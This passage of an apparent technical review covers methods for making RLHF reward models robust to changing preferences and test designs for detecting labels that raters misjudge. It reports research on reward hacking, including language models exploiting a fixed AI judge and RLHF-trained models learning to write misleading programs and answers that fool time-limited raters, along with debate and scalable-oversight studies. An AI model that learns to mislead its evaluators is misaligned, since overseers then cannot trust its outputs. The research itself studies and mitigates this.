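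Discounting also requires a value for γ. For sudden changes in the harmlessness data, the team calculated γ from the time of the change, which gives 0.91 for step 51 and 0.76 for step 81. A developer would rarely know when the change happened, and one who did could discard the older labels. A small synthetic test is more encouraging, since values from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy.

The paper's theoretical guarantee requires a known upper limit on total preference drift. For a given limit, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard analyses that assume fixed preferences.

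### Training for the worst case

Discounting works only if some of the training labels follow the new rule. Distributionally robust optimization is meant for developers who have no such labels. It trains a model to do as well as possible under the worst distribution Q that lies within a distance ρ, called the radius, of the training distribution P:

minimize over models [ maximum over Q within ρ of P ( average loss under Q ) ].

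Robust methods differ in which parts of the distribution they let vary. Xu and colleagues let prompts, responses and labels vary together. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim for robustness to new prompts. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, vary only the probability that raters prefer each response. TPO, Jian and Yang's 2026 method, varies the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences separately.

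Mandal and colleagues are unusual in training explicit reward models. In each small batch of comparisons, their algorithm gives more weight to those with the highest loss, up to a limit set by the radius. This reweights whole comparisons, including their labels, so it doesn't isolate prompts. The team trained on one collection of feedback data and tested on RewardBench, so the shift was compound. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% with standard training to 72.9% at a radius of 0.2, a gain about the size of its standard error. A larger radius prepares the model for a wider range of distributions, but accuracy fell to 61.0% at a radius of 0.4 and to 46.4%, no better than guessing, at 1.0.

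Xu and colleagues changed preferences deliberately. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on labels based on the score

r = α × anger + (1 − α) × fear,

where another model rated how strongly each text expressed the two emotions. In training, α was 0.1, so the labels mostly favored fearful text. The team then scored the trained models with larger values of α. Ordinary DPO did worse as the score moved toward anger, while two robust versions stayed stable and scored higher. This measures the result of training a language model, rather than a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs.

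In a second experiment, the training labels gave equal weight to two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity. The team tested the language models on five scores, three of which were not used in training, and the robust versions beat DPO on all five. Robust training also helped on a math benchmark, where the correct answers don't depend on preferences. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 there after ordinary DPO and at least 0.22 after one of the robust versions. Robust training may therefore also prevent more general damage, such as overfitting, and resistance to changed preferences may not explain its advantage on the five scores.

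That robust version gives each comparison a weight proportional to e^(loss/τ), and a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. With τ = 1, the necklace comparison would get 2.7 times as much weight if the rater chose the short answer (a loss of 1.31) as it would if the rater chose the long one (a loss of 0.31). Training therefore concentrates on labels that the model predicts badly. But if the dataset has only one label per pair, no choice of weights can reverse that label. The method can prepare the model for a new preference for short answers only to the extent that raters already chose short answers in some comparisons.

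### Varying only the preference probability

Kim and colleagues leave the prompts and responses alone. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that raters prefer the first response, and lets the true probability p be anything that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

If q is 80% and ρ is 0.1, the largest value the team tried, p can lie between 67% and 93%. ρ would have to be about 1.6 to cover the earlier drop from 80% with desktop readers to 30% with phone readers. If q is 100%, p cannot change at all, for any ρ. The method therefore offers no protection on pairs where the old raters were unanimous, even though new raters might disagree with all of them.

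To test the method, the team used a reward model called Eurus to define the true preference probabilities, and mixed in reversed preferences for training:

q_train = (1 − α) × q_true + α × (1 − q_true).

The paper calls this noise, with α = 0.3 as the low level and α = 0.6 as the high one. If 90% of raters truly prefer a response, the training probability is 66% at the low level and 42% at the high level. Low noise shrinks every majority, but high noise reverses it, which is closer to a complete change in preferences.

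The team then measured how often the trained language model's responses scored higher than the dataset's preferred responses. At the high noise level, the best version of DPO-PRO won 24.1% of the time and ordinary DPO won 21.8%. At the low noise level, ordinary DPO did slightly better, winning 28.2% of the time to DPO-PRO's 27.8%, although the paper's text describes DPO-PRO as better at every level. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 32.6% of the time and ordinary DPO won 29.8%, so some of DPO-PRO's benefit is unrelated to changed labels.

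In a second experiment, a language model had to turn priorities for a maternal health program into formulas for allocating phone calls. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% with clean labels to 63.9% with low noise. Corrupting the labels should not help this much, so the win rates may vary a lot by chance.

### Separate radii for groups, prompts and preferences

TPO extends the three-factor formula for a comparison by adding groups:

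Q(x, v, s) = Σ ω_g · Q_g(x) · P_g(v | x) · Q_g(s | x, v).

The sum runs over groups g, and ω_g is each group's share of the data. The Q factors can change, while P, the probability of each pair of responses given the prompt, stays as it was in training. One radius limits how much of the data can move between groups. A second limits how far training can shift a prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. A third limits the share of labels that can flip on any pair.

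The effect of the preference radius is easy to calculate. If the recorded winner of a comparison scores d points higher than the loser, the worst-case loss is

−log sigmoid(d) + ρ × max(0, d).

For a radius ρ below one half, this loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the target is 80% instead of 100%. For a radius of one half or more, the target is 50%. The radius makes the model less confident but never makes it favor the recorded loser, so the model is still wrong if the label reverses. Any gain in accuracy has to come from what the model learns about other pairs.

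Jian and Yang tested TPO on short social-media texts, again with labels from a mix of anger and fear. The score for anger made up 20% of the mix in training and 80% in the test of changed preferences. To change the groups, they altered the proportions of six clusters of similar texts. These are not groups of raters, so this test is a covariate shift. To change the prompts, they replaced at most one word with a synonym. The table gives the accuracy of the implicit reward, averaged over two Qwen and two Llama models:

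| What changed | DPO | TPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.9% | 86.9% | 2.1 points |
| Groups | 82.4% | 85.8% | 3.4 points |
| Prompts | 83.6% | 86.5% | 2.9 points |
| Preferences | 81.6% | 85.3% | 3.7 points |
| All three | 82.6% | 85.6% | 3.0 points |

TPO outperformed DPO by 3.7 points when preferences changed and by 2.1 points when nothing changed, so only about 1.6 points can reflect greater resistance to the change. Even this part was inconsistent, because when preferences changed, both Qwen models lost less accuracy with TPO than with DPO, but both Llama models lost slightly more.

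The radius meant for a given shift also wasn't always the one that helped most with it. On the smaller Qwen model, using only the preference radius raised accuracy under changed preferences from 82.9% to 83.3%, while using only the prompt radius raised it to 85.0%. This is easier to explain if the radii mostly prevent overfitting than if each protects against its own kind of shift.

The change from 20% to 80% anger may also have reversed fewer labels than it seems. With TPO, the smaller Llama model's error rates were 9.4% under the old labels and 11.8% under the new ones. If both tests used the same pairs, at most about 21% of the labels reversed, by the earlier bound on a model's two error rates. But Jian and Yang built their training pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, and they do not say whether they chose new pairs when the score changed. If they did, the responses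 changed too, and the result measures a compound shift.

### Inferring a new person's preferences from examples

Robust training produces one set of predictions for everyone. Sun, Xu and Wei (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) instead train a model to infer a new person's preferences from a few of that person's comparisons. The comparisons are included in the input, so the model needs no further training.

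The paper calls this fundamentally impossible if the examples record only which response the person chose, but its theorem covers only a single-layer transformer with linear attention, a simplified form of the architecture behind language models. This transformer averages the examples into a summary and applies a fixed linear function to it. The theorem shows that, for some populations and kinds of comparison, the transformer's predicted probabilities remain wrong for some people even with unlimited examples.

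For example, suppose a person's score for the first response is always d points higher than for the second. If we count a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(d/2). This average rises from 0.46 at d = 1 to only 0.96 at d = 4, because the curve flattens as d grows. A linear function that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 will therefore turn 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4. It would predict that a person with d = 4 chooses the first response 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%.

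The choices contain enough information here, because a choice rate of 98% corresponds to a difference of 4 in the Bradley-Terry formula. A model that could apply a curve instead of a straight line would get the right answer, so the theorem describes a limit of one architecture rather than of the choice data.

Sun and colleagues solve the problem by adding response times. They assume that a person accumulates evidence at a rate set by the difference in scores, with random fluctuations, and chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold. Choices are then faster when the difference is large, and

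average choice / average response time = 2d.

This ratio is proportional to d, so a linear function can recover d from it. In theory, estimating the ratio requires averaging over many people with identical preferences.

The team tested the idea with GPT-2 on simulated people and on data from 42 participants in an earlier study of food choices. For the simulated people, the kinds of comparison stayed the same and only the preferences were new. Accuracy at predicting a person's next choice was:

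| Test | Response times | Familiar preferences | New preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | No | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulated people | Yes | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, 16 examples | No | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food choices, 16 examples | Yes | 71.0% | 70.5% |

GPT-2 also adapted poorly without response times, although it differs from the transformer in the theorem. With only four examples of food choices, response times helped less, raising accuracy on new participants from 58.1% to 60.5%.

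The food experiment changes more than the labeling rule. Participants chose between two gambles, each giving them one of two foods at random. The model's input included each participant's own ratings of the foods, so it already contained their tastes. The model still had to infer how they combined the ratings, for example whether they avoided the risk of getting a food they disliked.

Response times may also be less informative for text. A rater needs more than a minute to read the 356-word necklace answer, however strong their preference is. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably and suggest looking for other signals of how strongly people prefer a response.

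### Noise, disagreement and real change

Several of these methods treat mistakes, disagreement and changed preferences as the same problem. Kim and colleagues count subjectivity, inconsistency and changes over time as sources of noise. Jian and Yang attribute preference-level shift to noisy feedback or to differences within a group.

The best prediction depends on why the labels disagree. Suppose 30% of labels on pairs like the necklace pair favor the short answer. If they are all slips, raters prefer the long answer every time. If they come from people with a lasting preference for short answers, the long answer will keep winning 70% of the time. If they are the most recent 30% of labels, next year's raters will probably choose the short answer. Discounting old labels can handle the last case if the dataset records dates. With a preference radius of 0.3, TPO's target would be an even split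 in all three cases.

Random errors also do less harm than consistent ones, as in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. When Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset with 10% of the labels randomly swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. A method's success against random flips is therefore weak evidence that it could handle a group of users who all dislike comparison tables. Jian and Yang found that the best method depended on the kind of error. A method designed for random flips did best when they flipped training labels at random, but TPO did best at high flip rates when they flipped the labels of the clearest pairs.

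Simulated changes are also more consistent than real ones, because a single formula or reward model usually determines every new label. Researchers could instead use human choices, for example by training on one group's choices in the Community Alignment dataset and testing on another group's, where both groups chose between the same responses.

A robustness radius is an assumption about how far preferences might shift. Jian and Yang chose theirs by accuracy on validation data labeled under the old preferences, which contains no information about the new ones. They list the difficulty of choosing radii among TPO's limitations. A developer could measure the shift by having new raters relabel old pairs, but could then train on the new labels.

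## Test designs for answers that raters misjudge

A reward model that has learned its raters' mistakes will agree with new labels from the same raters, so only labels based on better information can expose the problem. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that some evaluations of reward models use domains with known true answers, while others measure preferences. A test for misjudged answers needs both correctness labels and preference labels on the same pairs. Researchers can set up such a test by using people or AI judges with less information, time or skill to label the training data than to label the test data.

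### Working through 2,000 pairs

Suppose a developer collects uninformed and informed labels for a large set of pairs, holds out 2,000 pairs, and trains a reward model on the uninformed labels for the rest. The two labels agree on 1,500 of the held-out pairs and differ on 500. The model matches both labels on 85% of the 1,500 and matches the uninformed label on 70% of the 500.

| Held-out pairs | Number | Model matches uninformed label | Model matches informed label |
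|---|---|---|---|
| Labels agree | 1,500 | 1,275 | 1,275 |
| Labels differ | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,625 (81.25%) | 1,425 (71.25%) |

The model's predictions on the 1,500 pairs affect both scores equally, so the 10-point gap comes entirely from the 500. The informed score alone would be ambiguous, because a model whose errors had nothing to do with the raters' mistakes would get the same score if it was right on 71.25% of every kind of pair. That model would match the informed label on 71.25% of the 500 pairs instead of 30%.

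A score of 30% doesn't prove that bad labels caused the errors, because a model of this size may be unable to tell which of these responses is correct, whatever labels it is trained on. To check, the developer should train a comparison model on informed labels, with the same training pairs and starting model. If the comparison model scores 85% on the 1,500 pairs and 75% on the 500, its informed accuracy is 82.5%, and the uninformed labels lowered accuracy by 11.25 points. If it instead scores only 35% on the 500, the loss is 1.25 points, and better raters would hardly help.

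Some of the 500 disagreements will be slips. If both groups slip equally often, the model should side with each group on about half of those pairs. So if 200 of the 500 are slips, the model probably sided with the uninformed raters on about 100 of them and on about 250 (83%) of the other 300. The overall rate of 70% (350 of 500) would then understate the problem.

If one group labels less reliably than the other, the test can show a problem that doesn't exist. Suppose lay raters and experts would agree on every pair, but the experts rush and mislabel a quarter of the pairs at random. All 500 disagreements are then expert errors, and a model that is right 85% of the time matches the lay raters on 85% of them. Other experts should therefore relabel the 500 pairs and a sample of the other 1,500. Like comparisons of old and new raters, the test needs a baseline for how often people in the same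 group disagree.

### Withholding the source or the answer key

One way to make raters misjudge answers is to hide information from them, such as the answer key or the passage a question is about, and then compare their labels with labels made using that information. Both sets of labels follow the same standard, so a consistent difference between them reflects mistakes rather than taste.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to reward a stronger language model for its solutions to competition-style math problems. The judge saw each problem and solution but never the reference answer, which the team used only for measurement. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself.

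During training the rewards kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% in a comparison run where the answer key set the rewards, so the language model could have learned more from rewards based on the correct answers. This run serves the same purpose as the comparison model in the 2,000-pair test. However, the judge was a fixed language model, not a reward model trained on labels. Only the final answer counted, so the experiment does not cover proofs with a wrong step and a correct conclusion.

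Wen and colleagues did the equivalent with human raters by limiting their time. In the version whose reward model was trained on human judgments of similar answers, raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers to questions about long passages before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. When the team trained a language model on correctness instead, raters accepted a far smaller share of its wrong answers.

The rerun by Chandna and colleagues, who restored the missing passages, suggests that a developer who hides a text from the raters should still show it to both the reward model and the language model. Otherwise the developer cannot separate the effect of mistaken labels from the effect of missing inputs.

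### Lay raters in training, experts in testing

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge the result only at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chat assistant that was often wrong. One set came from the exam benchmark MMLU, and the other was about stories that participants had only five minutes to read. Accuracy was:

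| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant clearly helped, but participants still accepted some of its confident false claims. Even when the vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right on only 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions. A developer who kept only the most confident labels would still train on some wrong ones.

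The experiment had several limitations. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn when to trust the assistant. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task because these two people outperformed the model without its help. Nobody trained a model on the resulting labels, so the study shows how to create the gap between informed and uninformed labels but not what a reward model would learn from it.

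*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models on 155,577 comparisons by users of a public chatbot-comparison site. One of its test sets covers science and math, with labels from automatic checkers or people with relevant expertise. The prompts and responses also differ from those in training, so this is a compound shift. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) involves a compound shift too, and most fine-tuned reward models did much worse on it than the leading general-purpose language models. According to the paper, this may be because good legal preference data is scarce and general preferences hardly transfer to law. Having experts relabel some of the original training pairs, as in the two-by-two experiment, would show how much of such a shortfall comes from the labels.

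In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The laypeople rated all three chatbots favorably and about equally. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. If lay raters prefer answers they understand easily, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to favor less accurate ones. For Gemini, however, laypeople trusted answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. Both patterns are at most suggestive because the study had only 15 raters.

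MultiPref, the dataset that Jha analyzed, has labels from crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs. A developer could train one reward model on each group's labels. The two groups chose opposite winners in about 265 of the pairs on which each group agreed internally. With cross-validation, all 265 could serve as test pairs, and a result of 70% would have a standard error of 2.8 points. Since noise could account for many of these disagreements, new experts would have to relabel the 265 pairs before the test.

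### Labels before and after an outcome

A person can also label a response twice, before and after learning the outcome. Liang and colleagues did this in their 200-participant online study of shopping chatbots. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again.

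| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People first rated the two chatbots about equally, but their later ratings differed by more than a point. The same people gave both ratings and their requirements did not change, so a difference in taste cannot explain the drop. The study is therefore one of the clearest at separating what raters know from what they value, although it used ratings instead of comparisons, and people who didn't buy anything learned nothing new.

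Outcomes are harder to interpret when luck is involved. A doctor can recommend the right operation and the patient can still do badly, so a label based on one outcome may mark good advice as bad. The shopping study didn't have this problem because the product's features fully determined whether it met the requirement. In medicine, a developer would need to compare average outcomes across many similar cases.

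*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) applies the design to research proposals, which even experts find hard to judge. Reviewers scored ideas from people and language models before and after researchers carried out the projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the scores for expected effectiveness before the projects and actual effectiveness afterward. AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13 and human ideas from 4.83 to 4.78, so human ideas scored higher after execution, but that difference was not statistically significant.

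The later reviewers also had more to read, including experimental results, and they applied a higher standard of rigor, so both the input and the reviewers' knowledge changed. A cleaner test would have the reward model score only the original proposals, then compare its choices with reviewers' preferences before and after the projects. The pairs whose order reversed would serve the same purpose as the 500.

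### Labels with and without AI help

AI help can improve an uninformed rater's label without an expert. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic, such as the safety of mirror life. People then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

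The starting accuracy was below 50% partly by design, since about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Comparing the same people's answers to the same statements before and after the debate isolates the debate's effect. But 42% of the answers were still wrong after the debate, so a developer could not treat labels from this procedure as informed, even though they would be better than the originals. Carro and colleagues could measure the remaining errors only because they knew which statements were true.

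Some participants also judged a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as transfer, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is not evidence of transfer. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

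Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when help improves labels. A weak AI judge decided whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct, after seeing either the solver's arguments alone or both the solver's and a critic's. Adding the critic improved the judge's labels in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

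The critic made no difference in the other two combinations. In those, it was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both weaknesses on problems with known answers before relying on assisted labels.

Helping raters can also introduce new mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to training, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to the run with the answer key. But in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favored long critiques. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help people who can see the output of an AI system they know is usually right.

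Researchers can plant errors in AI advice to see how much people rely on it when it is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts rated teaching videos first alone and then with AI scores. The researchers had deliberately moved some of those scores by at least two points. If raters follow such errors, their assisted labels are not informed ones. The reference ratings have a similar weakness because the researcher who set them had read the AI's comments, so the paper also compares ratings with the experts' average from before they saw any AI advice.

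People who label the same item twice may stick to their first answer, or change it because they think the researchers expect them to. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) avoids this by giving each kind of assistance to a separate group of about 80 active raters and repeating the unaided condition alongside. This design requires more people, and differences between the groups add noise.

### Constructing a rule that fails on hard answers

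Researchers can also write the uninformed rule themselves, as in the experiments that simulate a change in preferences. To imitate raters' mistakes, this rule should agree with the informed rule on easy items and differ from it in a consistent direction on hard ones.

Wen and colleagues used such a rule for programming. In a pilot study, students checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The team therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, although a correct program had to pass all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. The rule's correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, nearly the 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's, and higher than the 0.49 between correctness and people's judgments. After the model was trained with this reward, people accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

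The team used this rule directly as the reward, but it would also suit a test of reward models. A developer could label pairs with the two simplest tests for one model and with the full set for the comparison model. The labels would cost little and contain no random errors, and using five or ten tests instead of two would narrow the gap between the two sets of labels. The main weakness is that the rule includes only mistakes the designer knows about.

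Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, simulated a rater who likes agreement. A language model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and s points for endorsing one, with s between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. The prompt described how suggestible the rater was. At test time, the prompt described a strict rater with s = 0, which the model had never encountered.

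The false-positive rate was 21.6% with these descriptions, compared with 47.9% without them and 47.6% when the team shuffled them. Three of the nine training runs showed no benefit. A model may be able to extrapolate to a better rater, but only if the developer can describe how the actual raters go wrong. The test used one-digit sums, so it does not show whether the method works on answers that are hard to check.

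Burns and colleagues found that a model can largely overcome random label errors, so these are a poor substitute for errors that follow a constructed rule. *ABC-Align* (2026) tests reward-model training with 5% to 20% of the teacher's labels flipped at random, and separately with a real teacher whose disagreements with people are concentrated on style. The style-biased teacher is a much better model of a rater who thinks a proof is good because it is well written.

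### Separating knowledge from values

Experts and lay raters may prefer different responses because the experts know more or because the two groups want different things. If a reward model's rankings match those of lay raters rather than experts, training it on expert labels might correct a mistake or might replace the users' preferences with the experts'.

Experts also differ among themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health. They had similar training and used the same instructions, but their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The paper attributes the disagreement to coherent but different clinical philosophies, including views on how directive an AI system should be. Averaging their ratings would produce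 a single label, but better information alone would not lead everyone to accept it.

A useful control gives lay raters the experts' facts without the experts' verdicts. For the two proofs, this could be a note that proof A divides by a quantity that can be zero. For advice about an operation, it could be the true success rate. Raters who then switch to the experts' choice probably lacked knowledge, while those who understand the facts and still disagree probably have different values.

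Suppose the developer tries this on the 500 pairs, and lay raters switch on 300. Another group reads equally long notes without the relevant facts and switches on 100. The facts then account for about 200 switches, or 40% of the disagreements. The remaining disagreements could reflect values, unclear or incomplete notes, or expert errors. A short quiz about each note would identify raters who had not understood it.

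The notes can also persuade raters without informing them. An expert who prefers proof B might list three faults in A and none in B. Notes should therefore cover both responses, and experts who don't know which response won should check them. Some notes could contain planted errors, as in *EduPanel*, to measure how readily raters accept what they read.

Developers can also fix the goal in advance, as Liang and colleagues did with their assigned requirements. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users without software expertise guide a language model as it writes a plan for a product, and an expert judges how well the plan reflects what the user intended. The expert's own taste in products should not affect this judgment, provided the expert understands the user's intention. Where a shared goal would be artificial, experts could judge whether a response is correct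 separately from which response they prefer. Their judgments of correctness would provide better-informed labels.

### Items that nobody can judge

All these designs need a way to judge the test items correctly, such as an expert, an answer key or a later outcome. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this requirement makes it hard to verify any method for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Extra information and time do not guarantee good judgments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people evaluating model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors.

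Observed outcomes can somewhat extend the range of answers a test can cover. For example, nobody may be able to say which of two research proposals is better until someone has tried both. But outcomes only help with questions that eventually have an observable result, and a developer may need the reward model before that result is available.

Consistency checks can reveal errors without a judge. Suppose a reward model compares "yes" and "no" as answers to whether a conjecture is true, and then as answers to whether it is false. If it prefers "yes" both times, one of the two comparisons is wrong. If this happens with 120 of 1,000 conjectures, at least 120 of the 2,000 comparisons are wrong, an error rate of at least 6%. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues did something similar by asking the assistant about each answer choice in a fresh conversation. These checks give only a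 lower bound on the error rate, because a model can be wrong about both forms of a conjecture without contradicting itself.

A mathematician who cannot judge a whole proof may still be able to break one step on purpose. The altered copy should score no higher than the original, even if the original contains other errors. However, planted errors may be easier to detect than ones that arise in training. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to write misleading programs through ordinary RLHF.

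Testing gaps of increasing size can make the final extrapolation less of a guess. In the programming design, the developer could train reward models on labels from 20, ten, five and two tests, and record how often each model matches its training labels when they are wrong. When Kenton and colleagues widened the gap by weakening their judge, the language model learned to exploit the judge sooner, though an extra round of debate made up for this. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the supervised system was 400 points stronger than its overseer on a chess-style rating scale, and less often with stronger systems.

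The developer can test the extrapolation by using the results at narrower gaps to predict the result at the widest gap before looking at it. If the prediction fails on items that people can check, there is little reason to trust the extrapolation on items they can't. If it succeeds, the developer still has to assume that the trend continues past the last item with a reliable label.
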